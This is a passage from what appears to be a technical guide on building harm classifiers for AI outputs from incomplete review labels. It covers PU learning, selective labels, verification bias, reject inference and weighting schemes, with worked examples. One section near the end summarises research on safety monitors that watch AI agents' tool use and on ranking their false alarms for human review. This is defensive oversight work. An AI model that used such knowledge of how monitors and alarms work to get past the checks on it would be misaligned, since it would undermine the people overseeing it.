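PU learning has a longer record in computer security, where known attacks provide the positives and most other traffic has no label. *Learning Robust Representations for Malicious Content Detection via Contrastive Sampling* (2025) describes an earlier system for detecting malicious web addresses. In its developers' tests on traffic from the payments company Ant Financial, the system reached up to 94.2 percent accuracy and found attack patterns that older tools had missed. Accuracy is a weak measure if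 most addresses are harmless, but a safety team would want to find new patterns like these.

Researchers have also used a related method on harmful text written by people. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) introduces PURPLE, a correction for underreporting that estimates how common something is in one group relative to another. Applied to online comments, PURPLE estimated the highest rates of hate speech in comments that referred to people who are transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual. It also picked out possible "hidden toxic" comments, which the dataset did not label as toxic. These deserved another look, because a substantial minority of annotators had rated them toxic. But they were borderline comments that people had already read, and finding those is easier than finding harm that nobody has seen.

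Little work applies PU learning to AI outputs, and as of late 2026 no one seems to have published a harm classifier for language-model outputs trained this way. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) applies the idea to generated medical reports, while Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, use known safe behavior as the positives to find false alarms. One possible reason for the gap is that developers can ask a language model to label both harmful and harmless examples, which makes a method for learning without harmless labels less attractive. The evidence that PU learning works on this problem comes mostly from theory and other fields.

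### When some labels of both kinds exist

If reviewers have confirmed some outputs as harmless and others as harmful, the developer can use semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labeled set with a large unlabeled one. The example log has 600 flagged outputs and 400 that reviewers passed, although all of them came from referrals. An audit could add a more representative sample. The developer doesn't need to know π to use these methods, because the model itself assigns provisional labels to the unlabeled outputs.

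Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tested three such methods. In FixMatch, the simplest, the model classifies a lightly altered version of an unlabeled text. If it is confident enough, its answer becomes a provisional label, and the model trains to give the same answer for a heavily altered version. MarginMatch also checks that the model has favored that label consistently during training, rather than relying on a single prediction. MultiMatch uses three classifiers on top of a shared model and takes into account whether they agree.

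The method has to alter the text in a way that preserves its original label. Backtranslation, a common technique, translates a text into another language and back, but the researchers found that this often changed too little or, with Russian, changed the meaning completely. They instead had two language models without the usual safety restrictions find the words that carried a possible harmful meaning, replace them with alternatives that kept the same intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest.

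They trained a model with 180 million parameters on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts and responses with safety labels. Each run used the labels of either 200 or 2,000 examples, half of them harmful, and treated the rest of the training data as unlabeled. The table gives F1 on the harmful class, averaged over three random selections of labeled examples.

| Training method | Prompts, 200 labels | Prompts, 2,000 labels | Responses, 200 labels | Responses, 2,000 labels |
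|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples only | 74.8 | 82.8 | 58.6 | 68.9 |
| FixMatch, backtranslation | 74.6 | 84.6 | 61.0 | 69.3 |
| FixMatch, model rewriting | 78.3 | 85.4 | 60.4 | 70.0 |
| MarginMatch, backtranslation | 76.7 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 68.6 |
| MarginMatch, model rewriting | 78.3 | 85.5 | 58.8 | 69.1 |
| MultiMatch, backtranslation | 78.0 | 84.0 | 61.1 | 70.9 |
| MultiMatch, model rewriting | 79.5 | 85.6 | 60.7 | 70.4 |

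With labels for the whole training set, the model scored 87.0 on prompts and 72.1 on responses. MultiMatch came within 1.4 points of that prompt score with only 2,000 labels. But most of that performance came from the labels. Increasing the labels from 200 to 2,000 raised ordinary training's score by 8 points on prompts and 10 on responses, while with 200 labels the best semi-supervised method added 4.7 points on prompts and 2.5 on responses.

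On prompts, rewriting by language models beat backtranslation for every method. On responses, it did slightly worse with 200 labels and about equally well with 2,000. Dinută and colleagues suggest that their small rewriting models handled some texts poorly and produced noisy versions. The choice mattered much more on prompts from another dataset, Aegis 2.0. With 200 labels, ordinary training scored 64.2, while the three methods scored 54.6 to 57.1 with backtranslation and 67.0 to 67.2 with rewriting. Using unlabeled data with poorly chosen alterations could therefore give worse results than not using it at all.

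Once the model had 2,000 labels, adding unlabeled data with either technique lowered its scores on the prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Ordinary training scored 65.9, compared with about 63 for backtranslation and between 57.9 and 59.5 for rewriting. The researchers point to the small size of their model and to their use of a single dataset for all the unlabeled texts. The model may have become better at recognizing harm in WildGuardMix but worse at recognizing it elsewhere.

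A production log would be a harder test than any of these because flagged outputs are not a random sample of harmful ones. Dinută and colleagues drew their labeled examples at random within each class, so every kind of harm in the dataset could be included. A model that has learned mainly from flagged abuse may classify polite fraud advice as harmless with high confidence. FixMatch would then use that prediction as a provisional label and train the model to repeat it.

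## Leaving out unreviewed outputs: the selective labels problem

A developer who doesn't trust provisional labels can drop the unreviewed outputs and use only those that a reviewer has read. In the example log, this leaves 1,000 outputs, each labeled by a person who read it, and discards the other 99,000. But 60 percent of the remaining outputs are harmful, compared with 2 percent of the whole log, so they are far from representative of what the assistant writes.

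*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail hearings to explain the problem. Researchers want to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if released before trial, but they can see whether a defendant returned only if a judge granted release. In a log of AI outputs, an output corresponds to a defendant, harm to a missed court date, and referral for review to release.

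The comparison with bail isn't exact, because judges release defendants who seem safe, while users and filters select outputs for review because they seem dangerous. A model trained on released defendants therefore tends to underestimate the risk from jailed ones, while a classifier trained on reviewed outputs tends to overestimate the harm in the rest. Developers can also find out whether an unreviewed output is harmful by having someone read it, whereas bail researchers can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date.

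### A referral system that looks perfect

Suppose the developer uses the reviewed outputs to check how well the referral system works. The system referred 600 of the 2,000 harmful outputs, but the check will show that it caught all of them, because reviewers read only what the system referred. The system also left alone 97,600 of the 98,000 harmless outputs, or 99.6 percent, but the check will put that figure at zero, because the only known harmless outputs are the 400 it referred.

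A new filter that caught all 2,000 harmful outputs would get no credit for the improvement, because it could only tie with the old filter on the 600 that reviewers know about. The core problem, which D’Amour (2025) identifies in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

Medical researchers call the error verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above some threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that works if some patients with normal results also have the definitive test. For each test result, it applies the disease rate among those who had the definitive test to everyone with that result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical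 methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the correction with a hypothetical cancer scan.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. The corrected figure was 67 of 117, or 57 percent. In the example log, the equivalent correction is the audit of 500 unflagged outputs, which lowers the referral system's apparent catch rate from 100 percent to about 30 percent.

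The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors had biopsied the patients with normal scans who had worrying symptoms, 5 in 40 would overstate the disease rate among the other patients with normal scans. Randomly sampling outputs from a log avoids this bias, but collecting outputs that employees found suspicious does not.

The result can also depend on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected catch rate would have been 87 percent, and with none it would have been 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100 percent because it had found no missed cases. Finding one would have cut the rate to 70 percent. In a study of heart scans that found 32 missed cases, changing that number by seven or eight moved the estimate of 65 percent by only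 three points. An audit that found only one or two missed harms is therefore weak evidence, however large it was.

### Re-reading the labels most likely to be wrong

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) shows what selective review can and can't establish. The researchers collected 124,757 conversations from GitHub, a site where people develop software together. A language model labeled 805 of them toxic and scored every conversation on eight traits, such as escalating tension and subtle criticism. A much simpler model, trained on 898 conversations that people had labeled, then used those scores to pick out 1,874 labels that were likely to be wrong.

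Two of the researchers re-read those 1,874 conversations in about 16 hours. They changed 155 labels from non-toxic to toxic and 14 from toxic to non-toxic, so 9 percent of the labels they checked were wrong. That rate doesn't apply to the other 122,883 conversations, because the second model had picked these 1,874 for labels that looked like mistakes. The re-reading also doesn't show that the other labels are correct.

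Rahman and colleagues therefore checked 5,000 random conversations from the rest. Of the 4,800 labeled non-toxic, 4 were toxic, and of the 200 labeled toxic, 7 were not. Scaled up, these results suggest that about 129 wrong labels remained, roughly 100 of them on toxic conversations that the language model had missed. By this estimate, the targeted re-reading had found about 60 percent of the model's misses in 16 hours while covering only 1.5 percent of the data.

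The 95 percent interval for the number of toxic conversations still missed runs from about 30 to 260. The final dataset labels 946 conversations toxic, which is probably between 78 and 97 percent of the toxic ones. The paper also estimates that 99.90 percent of the labels are correct, but labeling every conversation non-toxic would have been correct about 99.2 percent of the time. The true number of misses could be higher if the reviewers tended to miss the same kinds of toxic conversations as the model. They saw the model's verdict and explanation when they re-read the suspect labels, and they followed the same procedure for the random sample.

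### When reviewed outputs are enough

Biased selection doesn't always spoil training. Suppose all the harm in the example log falls into two groups a classifier can recognize, heated outputs and investment pitches, and that within each group, harmful and harmless outputs are equally likely to be reviewed.

| Group | Harmful | Harmless | Reviewed | Harmful share of group | Harmful share of reviewed |
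|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated outputs | 1,000 | 600 | 864 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Investment pitches | 1,000 | 1,270 | 136 | 44% | 44% |
| Everything else | 0 | 96,130 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |

Reviewers read 54 percent of the heated outputs but only 6 percent of the pitches. This doesn't distort the scores, because a classifier trained on the reviewed outputs learns the correct share of harm in each group. If the developer had counted unreviewed outputs as acceptable, the classifier would have scored pitches below 0.03, since only 60 of the 2,270 pitches have flags. Leaving out the unreviewed outputs corrects the error that this uneven flagging causes in a classifier trained on the whole log.

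The repair works only if the classifier is flexible enough to fit both groups. A very simple one may fit heated outputs at the expense of pitches, because heated outputs make up 86 percent of the reviews. The developer can counter this with inverse-probability weighting, which makes each pitch count about nine times as much as a heated output.

The outputs in the last row of the table are a bigger problem. The classifier's training data includes no recipes or cover letters, so its scores for them depend entirely on how it extrapolates. If it fell back on the average label in its training data, it would give each one a score of 0.6 and block nearly the whole log. A pretrained language model would probably do better, but we can't confirm that with the reviewed outputs. An audit sample would help with both training and testing, because most of the outputs in it would come from this group.

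### Hidden reasons for review

The scores can also be wrong when people refer outputs for reasons that the classifier can't detect. Suppose an assistant has given 10,000 answers about drug doses, of which 100 are wrong, and a small classifier can't distinguish right doses from wrong ones. Users who know the correct dose report 50 of the wrong answers, and confused users report 5 of the right ones. Reviewers read these 55 answers and find 50 of them, or 91 percent, harmful. The classifier learns to treat every answer about doses as more dangerous than a heated output, although only 1 percent of the dose answers are wrong.

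Heart specialists may face the same reversal. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) to predict which emergency patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Doctors can tell who needs the procedure only by examining the arteries with a catheter, so the models learned only from patients who had been catheterized.

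The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the three models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. For patients who had no such testing, the researchers checked the scores against deaths and serious heart problems in the next 30 days. There the AUCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, which means the models tended to give lower scores to patients who had these outcomes than to those who didn't.

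The researchers attribute this to doctors also considering symptoms and blood tests. Doctors may send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization because something else looks alarming, so among catheterized patients a normal ECG can be associated with disease. A model given only the ECG then learns to treat normal recordings as a sign of disease.

Part of the drop could come from measuring a different outcome, since people die or have heart trouble for reasons other than a missed blockage. A second experiment is more convincing because it used the same untested patients and the same outcome for every model. Models trained to detect kinds of heart attack that are more likely to show up on an ECG reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which may not show up on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. Among untested patients, 34.3 percent of those in the lowest tenth of its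 scores had a serious event, compared with 5.7 percent of those in the highest tenth.

In a simulation, weighting cases by their chance of being tested fixed the selective labels problem only when the weights included hidden information as well as the information available to the model. A developer who wants to correct for selective review therefore needs to record why each output was referred, including any complaint that came with it.

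### Using differences between reviewers

If nobody recorded the reasons, differences between decision-makers can sometimes be used instead. Some judges release far more defendants than others. When courts assign cases at random, the defendants whom only a lenient judge would release provide information about those whom strict judges jail. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method called contraction, which starts with everyone the most lenient judge released and removes the defendants an algorithm scores as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers can then compare how often the remaining defendants and those the stricter judge released failed to return to court.

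*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes. The corrected algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately than conventional ones, which are trained only on released defendants.

A company could create similar differences on purpose, for example by running a filter on all its medical answers with a low threshold for a random half and a high threshold for the other half.

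| Threshold | Share of answers reviewed | Share of answers found harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 10% |
| High | 10% | 6% |

The low threshold sent an extra 20 percent of answers to reviewers, who found an extra 4 percent harmful. The harm rate among the extra answers was therefore 4 / 20, or 20 percent. If the extra answers are typical of all medical answers, the overall harm rate is also 20 percent.

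Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when this last step is valid. Besides random assignment, it requires that any hidden factors that determine how much the choice of decision-maker matters be unrelated to the hidden factors that predict the outcome. They consider this condition too strong for many real cases. It is doubtful here because the filter presumably gives the safest answers the lowest scores, so nobody reviews them at either threshold.

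Without that assumption, the data support only a range for the overall rate of harmful answers. Reviewers found 10 percent of the answers in the low-threshold half harmful and didn't read another 70 percent, so the overall rate is between 10 and 80 percent. The other half alone would give a range of 6 to 96 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the best range runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. They then train a classifier to minimize its worst possible error rate within such ranges.

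They tested both approaches on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment records. They invented ten loan officers, assigned one to each application at random, and hid the repayment record whenever the officer refused the loan. The officers' decisions depended partly on a variable that the classifiers couldn't see. Weighting by the recorded features did about as well as training on only the visible records. The new methods were more accurate, and their advantage grew as the hidden variable mattered more. The cautious method based on ranges did better than the exact estimate even when the exact estimate's assumption was true, perhaps because the exact estimate requires dividing by a small and uncertain number. Differences among real officers may be less useful to these methods than the differences among the invented ones.

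### Borrowing labels where experts agree

Differences between decision-makers provide no information about cases they all treat alike. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If no judge ever releases such defendants, weighting cannot supply the missing outcomes. The researchers propose using the experts' decision as the label wherever a model predicts that the chance of seeing the outcome is below some cutoff.

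They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decided whether to investigate, and for investigated calls the data included whether the child was removed from home within two years. The researchers added labels for calls with less than a 5 percent chance of investigation. This didn't change overall performance on the real data, probably because few calls fell below the cutoff. In a partly artificial version with many such calls, the added labels helped considerably. A model trained only on investigated calls made poor predictions for the calls that workers had confidently dismissed, and tests on investigated calls alone didn't reveal the problem. But the researchers constructed the artificial labels so that workers' confident dismissals were always right, which means the experiment can't show how often real experts are right when they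 confidently dismiss a case.

A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), extends the method to records where only one expert saw each case. It also warns that experts may agree because they share a bias or a mistaken belief, which the data alone can't rule out.

Agreement may mean even less in a log of AI outputs than on a hotline, where the worker has at least heard the call. In the log with heated outputs and investment pitches, a cutoff of 5 percent would correctly label everything outside those two groups acceptable. A cutoff of 10 percent would also label the 2,134 unreviewed pitches acceptable, including 940 frauds, even though users had only failed to report them and hadn't judged them honest.

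### Filling in the missing labels

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, consider hospital records in which doctors test some groups of patients more than others and every untested patient counts as healthy. Their expectation-maximization method first trains one model on only the tested patients and a second to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, t(x). It then gives every untested patient a provisional probability of disease, p, retrains on all the patients, updates the probabilities and repeats.

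During retraining, each untested patient adds an extra penalty of

−p log(1 − f(x) t(x)),

where f(x) is the model's score. The penalty lowers scores most where tests are common, to offset the advantage that heavily tested groups would otherwise have. If a patient had no chance of a test, t(x) is zero and so is the penalty, so the model keeps its original guess.

In simulated data where a quarter of patients were tested, counting the untested as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657. Training only on tested patients raised it to 0.815, and expectation-maximization reached 0.787. This strongly supports leaving out unlabeled cases instead of calling them negative, at least when the recorded features explain who was tested. But training only on tested patients was less reliable than expectation-maximization, with an AUC of 0.623 in the worst simulation compared with 0.768.

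On the records of 5,301 hospital patients at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, expectation-maximization did better than training only on the tested patients. Its median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the true labels. The testing decisions were again simulated, because the hospital had tested about 90 percent of the patients. When tests were rare, none of the methods did much to reduce the differences in performance between groups. Reviewers in the example log read only 1 percent of the outputs, so the developer shouldn't expect the method to make up for so few reviews.

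### Accepting a range

Developers who don't want to make any of these assumptions can report upper and lower limits on prevalence instead of an estimate. In the example log, reviewers found 600 harmful outputs and nobody read 99,000, so prevalence is between 0.6 and 99.6 percent. That range is too wide for setting a threshold, but limits can still help compare classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on only 300 outputs, their error counts can't differ by more than 300, whatever the missing labels are. Reviewing those 300 outputs shows which classifier is more accurate on the log.

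Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this reasoning to algorithms that regulators might examine for accuracy and fairness. Without assuming anything about why some outcomes are missing, they can sometimes show that an existing algorithm could be improved. They then construct a replacement that is more accurate for each of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. To get exact figures, they must assume that the recorded features account for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had a real chance of being observed.

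Limits can also guide further review. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates limits on the average loss in the worst share of cases and ranks possible new labels by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. A developer could use a similar ranking to decide which unreviewed outputs to read next.

### What lenders do about refused applicants

Banks have long faced the same choice. A bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, but it has to score everyone who applies. Credit analysts call filling in the missing outcomes reject inference. The simplest approach is to skip it and train only on accepted applicants. Banks can also count every refused applicant as a defaulter. Like counting unflagged outputs as acceptable, this treats an earlier decision as the outcome, though it assumes the outcome was bad rather than good. Or they can use the current model to assign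 likely outcomes to refused applicants. This adds little information if the model was trained only on accepted applicants, because the new labels mostly repeat its predictions. Refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere provide better evidence, if the bank can find out whether they repaid.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that training only on accepted applicants can steer a lender's model toward the wrong goal when that model decides who gets a loan, and therefore which repayments the lender sees. A safety team runs a similar risk if a classifier trained on past reviews chooses which outputs people review next. If the classifier gives polite fraud a low score, reviewers won't see any, and the next version will have no examples of it to learn from.

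A bank can break this cycle by lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse, but it loses money on those who default. A developer can do the same by sending a small random share of low-scoring outputs to reviewers, and it pays only for the reviewers' time.

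## Discounting unflagged outputs

A developer can also keep unreviewed outputs in the training set but let them count for less than confirmed examples. The simplest form of discounting multiplies the penalty for every unflagged output by the same weight. A more careful form gives each output its own weight, based on how likely it is to be harmful. Developers can also change the label itself to a number between 0 and 1 or to a category between safe and unsafe.

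### One weight for every unflagged output

Suppose every unflagged output counts as a harmless example with weight γ. Take a group of outputs that share the same features and have the same chance p of being harmful. Under SCAR, a share cp of them have flags, so the average penalty is

−cp log f − γ(1 − cp) log(1 − f),

which is smallest when

f = cp / (cp + γ(1 − cp)).

At γ = 1, the score is the probability of a flag, as it is for a classifier that counts unflagged outputs as acceptable. Lowering γ raises every score. The table gives the scores at 30 percent coverage.

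| True chance of harm | Score at γ = 1 | Score at γ = 0.176 | Score at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The outputs are in the same order in every column because the weight multiplies each output's odds, f / (1 − f), by 1/γ. At γ = 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 catches every output with more than a 30 percent chance of being harmful. With ample data and a flexible model, a developer could catch the same outputs by training without a discount and setting the threshold at 0.09.

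A uniform weight therefore can't correct for uneven flagging. In the log where people rarely flag polite harm, fraud advice had scored no higher than a probably harmless heated output, and the two still tie at 0.39 when γ = 0.1.

The middle column uses the weights that Bekker and Davis give for a threshold of 0.5. Each flagged output gets a weight of 1 − c/2 and each unflagged one gets c/2, so γ, the ratio of the unflagged weight to the flagged one, is 0.176 when c is 0.3. This puts the threshold in the right place, but the scores still aren't probabilities, since an output that is certain to be harmful scores only 0.71. The developer also has to know c, which was estimated from an audit of 500 outputs at between 17 and 52 percent, so the right γ could be from 0.09 to 0.35.

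Lee and Liu (2003), in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, do not need c because they give the flagged and unflagged groups the same total weight. In the example log, that makes γ about 0.006. They prove that if the features fully determine which outputs are harmful, a threshold of 0.5 then classifies every output correctly. Bekker and Davis point out that when the features don't fully determine this, the threshold corresponds to a probability of harm equal to the prevalence. In the example log, the classifier would treat as harmful any output with more than a 2 percent chance of being so.

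Lee and Liu tested their method on messages from 20 online discussion groups, treating each group in turn as the positive class and hiding some of its labels at random. The average F1 was 76 with no labels hidden, 75 with 30 percent hidden, and 66 with 70 percent hidden. The 70 percent case matches the example log's coverage. Some of the drop probably came from having fewer positive examples, and no choice of weight can replace those.

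### When the weight does more than move the threshold, or less

A simple classifier can't fit every output, and the weights influence which ones it gets wrong. Changing γ can therefore change the order of the scores as well as their size.

In a large neural network, the weight may end up with almost no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, with weights that favored one class or the other by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect. A network that can fit every training example doesn't have to make some mistakes to avoid others, so how heavily each mistake is weighted matters little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting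 in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading effect.

The weights also had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the training labels, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too. Harmful outputs that nobody flagged are mislabeled in the same way, so a network that trains for long enough could memorize them as harmless even if each one has a very small weight.

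Most harm classifiers probably stop training well before that point. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. But if a developer stops early, the effect depends on both γ and when training stops. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserved some of the effect, so the strength of the regularization also matters. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve the effect.

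Removing examples worked better than down-weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton left out part of one class, the networks kept favoring the other class, and adjusting the weights didn't undo this. For a classifier that fits the flag probabilities perfectly, keeping 2.4 percent of the unflagged outputs has the same effect as setting γ to 0.024. For a large network that trains for a long time, using fewer unflagged outputs is more dependable than down-weighting them, and moving the threshold is simpler than either.

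### A separate weight for each output

Elkan and Noto derive weights that differ from one output to the next. Suppose 1,000 outputs each have a 90 percent chance of being harmful. About 900 of them are harmful, and at 30 percent coverage 270 have flags. That leaves 730 without a flag, of which 630 are harmful and 100 are harmless. An unflagged output in this group therefore has a 630 / 730, or 86 percent, chance of being harmful. In general, that chance is

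w = p(1 − c) / (1 − cp).

Each unflagged output then enters the training set twice, once as a harmful example with weight w and once as a harmless example with weight 1 − w. Flagged outputs enter once, as harmful examples with full weight. In the group of 1,000, the weights of the harmful examples add up to 270 + 730 × 0.86 ≈ 900 and those of the harmless examples to about 100, so the classifier learns the correct score of 0.9. No single γ can produce the correct score for every output.

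The two copies have the same effect as one example with a soft label of 0.86 instead of 0 or 1. The benefit comes from using a different label for each output. If the developer gave every unflagged output the same soft label, such as the residual harm rate of 0.014, the scores in this group would rise only from 0.27 to 0.28, and their order would stay the same.

Since the developer doesn't know p, the method takes two rounds of training. A first classifier learns the probability of a flag, g(x), and the weights follow from

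w = (1 − c)/c × g(x) / (1 − g(x)).

The weight is sensitive to the coverage, c. For an output with g(x) = 0.27, the weight is 0.86 if coverage is 30 percent but 0.34 if it is 52 percent. At 17 percent coverage the formula gives 1.81, which is impossible for a probability, so either coverage is higher than that or the classifier's score is wrong.

With unlimited data, separate weights give the same scores as dividing by coverage. In Elkan and Noto's test on protein records, separate weights did slightly better, with an F1 of 94.2, compared with 93.1 for dividing and 92.8 for a uniform weight. Elkan and Noto chose the uniform weight by trying many values on held-out data, which required 621 rounds of training instead of two. At a setting where an expert would have to review 100 irrelevant records, the uniform weight missed 9.6 percent of the relevant proteins and the separate weights missed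 7.6 percent. The comparison favors separate weights, but it comes from a single, easy dataset.

The formula also depends on SCAR, the assumption that all harmful outputs are equally likely to be flagged. If people flag only 6 percent of harmful fraud advice and the developer uses the average coverage of 30 percent, an unflagged piece of advice that is certainly harmful gets a weight of 0.15 instead of 1. The output then counts mostly as a harmless example.

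Training can fail if the developer skips the first round for efficiency and lets the classifier update the weights from its own scores as it trains, as Bekker and colleagues show. If the classifier scores every output 1, the formula gives every unflagged output a weight of 1 as a harmful example. The total penalty is then zero, so the classifier can minimize it by calling everything harmful. The developer can avoid this by holding the weights fixed during each round of training.

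### Weights that depend on the flagging propensity

Inverse-propensity weights, which correct for uneven flagging, count each flagged output 1/e(x) times as a harmful example and 1 − 1/e(x) times, a negative number, as a harmless one. Each unflagged output counts once as harmless. A harmful output gets a flag with probability e, so on average it counts

e × 1/e = 1

time as harmful and

e × (1 − 1/e) + (1 − e) = 0

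times as harmless. Harmless outputs never get flags, so they always count once as harmless. The weighted data therefore match the fully labeled data on average, which is how Bekker and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased.

The correction is unreliable when propensities are too small. With a propensity of 6 percent, the number of flags on the 1,000 polite harmful outputs would typically vary by about 7 or 8, which changes their weighted total by about 125. With a propensity of 0.6 percent, there would be only about six flags, each with a weight of about 167, and the total would typically be off by about 400. A developer could limit the weights to 10 so that no single output dominates, but the 60 flagged polite outputs in the example log would then count as 600 harmful outputs instead of 1,000.

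Errors in the estimated propensity also distort the weights. If the developer estimated the propensity for polite harm at 3 percent instead of 6, the 60 flagged outputs would stand for 2,000, and at 12 percent they would stand for 500. Underestimates are more dangerous because the weight grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero.

*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by rescaling the weights to add up to a known total. This removes the error completely if every estimate is too low by the same factor, but it helps less if only the estimate for polite harm is too low. With that estimate at 3 percent, the rescaled weights would imply 1,333 polite harmful outputs and 667 abusive ones, instead of 1,000 of each. In its experiments on handwritten digits with uneven labels, the weights raised the accuracy of the non-negative estimator from 87.8 to 92.5 percent. On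 data about Alzheimer's disease, accuracy rose only from 69.2 to 69.4 percent.

Someone still has to estimate the propensities. A network that learns to predict flags can memorize which outputs were flagged, giving those a propensity of 1 and the rest 0. Every flagged output would then count once, with no correction. Wang, Chen and colleagues try to prevent this with a penalty that applies when the estimated propensities don't add up to the number of flags. But memorized propensities do add up to that number, so the penalty alone can't rule them out.

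To distinguish a low rate of flagging from a low rate of harm, Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features the classifier uses. If it depended only on an output's language, for example, the developer could apply SCAR methods within each language but would still need an audit or another assumption to find each language's coverage.

Reviewers can also provide more information than a yes or no. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, use a confidence score for each flagged example, such as the share of annotators who called it harmful. The propensity is then

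e(x) = P(flag | x) / P(harmful | x),

with the confidence score as the denominator. They prove that the scores can be systematically too high or too low and still lead to the best possible ranking, as long as their order is right. However, every kind of harm must have some chance of a flag, and reviewers have to judge how often outputs with the same features are harmful. If they also use information the classifier lacks, such as whether a company in an investment pitch exists, their confidence measures something else.

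### Reducing the weight of doubtful alarms

In October 2026, Yan and colleagues applied individual weights to the opposite problem, where the flags are doubtful. Safety monitors watch AI agents as they use tools and raise an alarm when a sequence of actions looks dangerous. Across four combinations of monitor and test dataset, 39.4 to 57.9 percent of the alarms were false. The researchers wanted to rank the alarms, without using any labels on them, so that human reviewers would see the likely false ones first.

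Each combination had 40 action sequences that were known to be safe and had raised no alarm. These weren't representative of the false alarms because, in PU terms, a safe sequence that raised an alarm had no chance of entering the labeled set. Inverse-propensity weighting can't correct for that, since it would require dividing by a probability of zero. An existing method that models uneven selection scored 54.1 out of 100 on a measure that summarizes precision at every level of recall, compared with 53.4 for the monitors' own scores.

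Yan and colleagues train a classifier to rank the known safe sequences above the alarms. If every alarm counted equally, training would push false alarms down the ranking along with genuine ones. They therefore give each alarm a protection weight q between 0 and 1 and multiply its penalty by 1 − q. Alarms that look more like safe behavior get a higher q, so doubtful cases are penalized less without being labeled safe. They also shift the representations of known safe sequences toward the monitor's decision boundary, where false alarms are more likely to be. They then combine the rankings of several models and refine the result using similarities among the alarms.

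The full system scored 64.4, compared with 59.2 for the best of eight other PU methods. If reviewers checked the top 5 percent of alarms, or 27 out of 510, they would find about 23 false ones with this system, 17 with the best alternative, 13 with random selection and 12 with the monitors' scores. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, 638 of them false, the top 5 percent contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for the same alternative. More than half of the alarms at the top of that list were genuine, so a company couldn't safely dismiss them without review. Yan and colleagues present the system as a way to order reviews, and it leaves the monitor's decisions in place.

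The protection weights account for little of this success. Adding them together with the shifted safe examples raised the score from 58.4 to 60.4, less than a third of the total improvement, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The weights were also small, adding up to only 1 to 2.4 percent of the alarms, although almost half of the alarms were false. Yet multiplying that total by eight lowered the system's score from 64.4 to 61.5.

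### A label between safe and unsafe

Some developers add a third category instead of adjusting weights. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of safety classifiers that label prompts and responses as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The team calls content controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or on which application's rules apply. Few of the 1.19 million training examples initially had that label, so the team had to find more.

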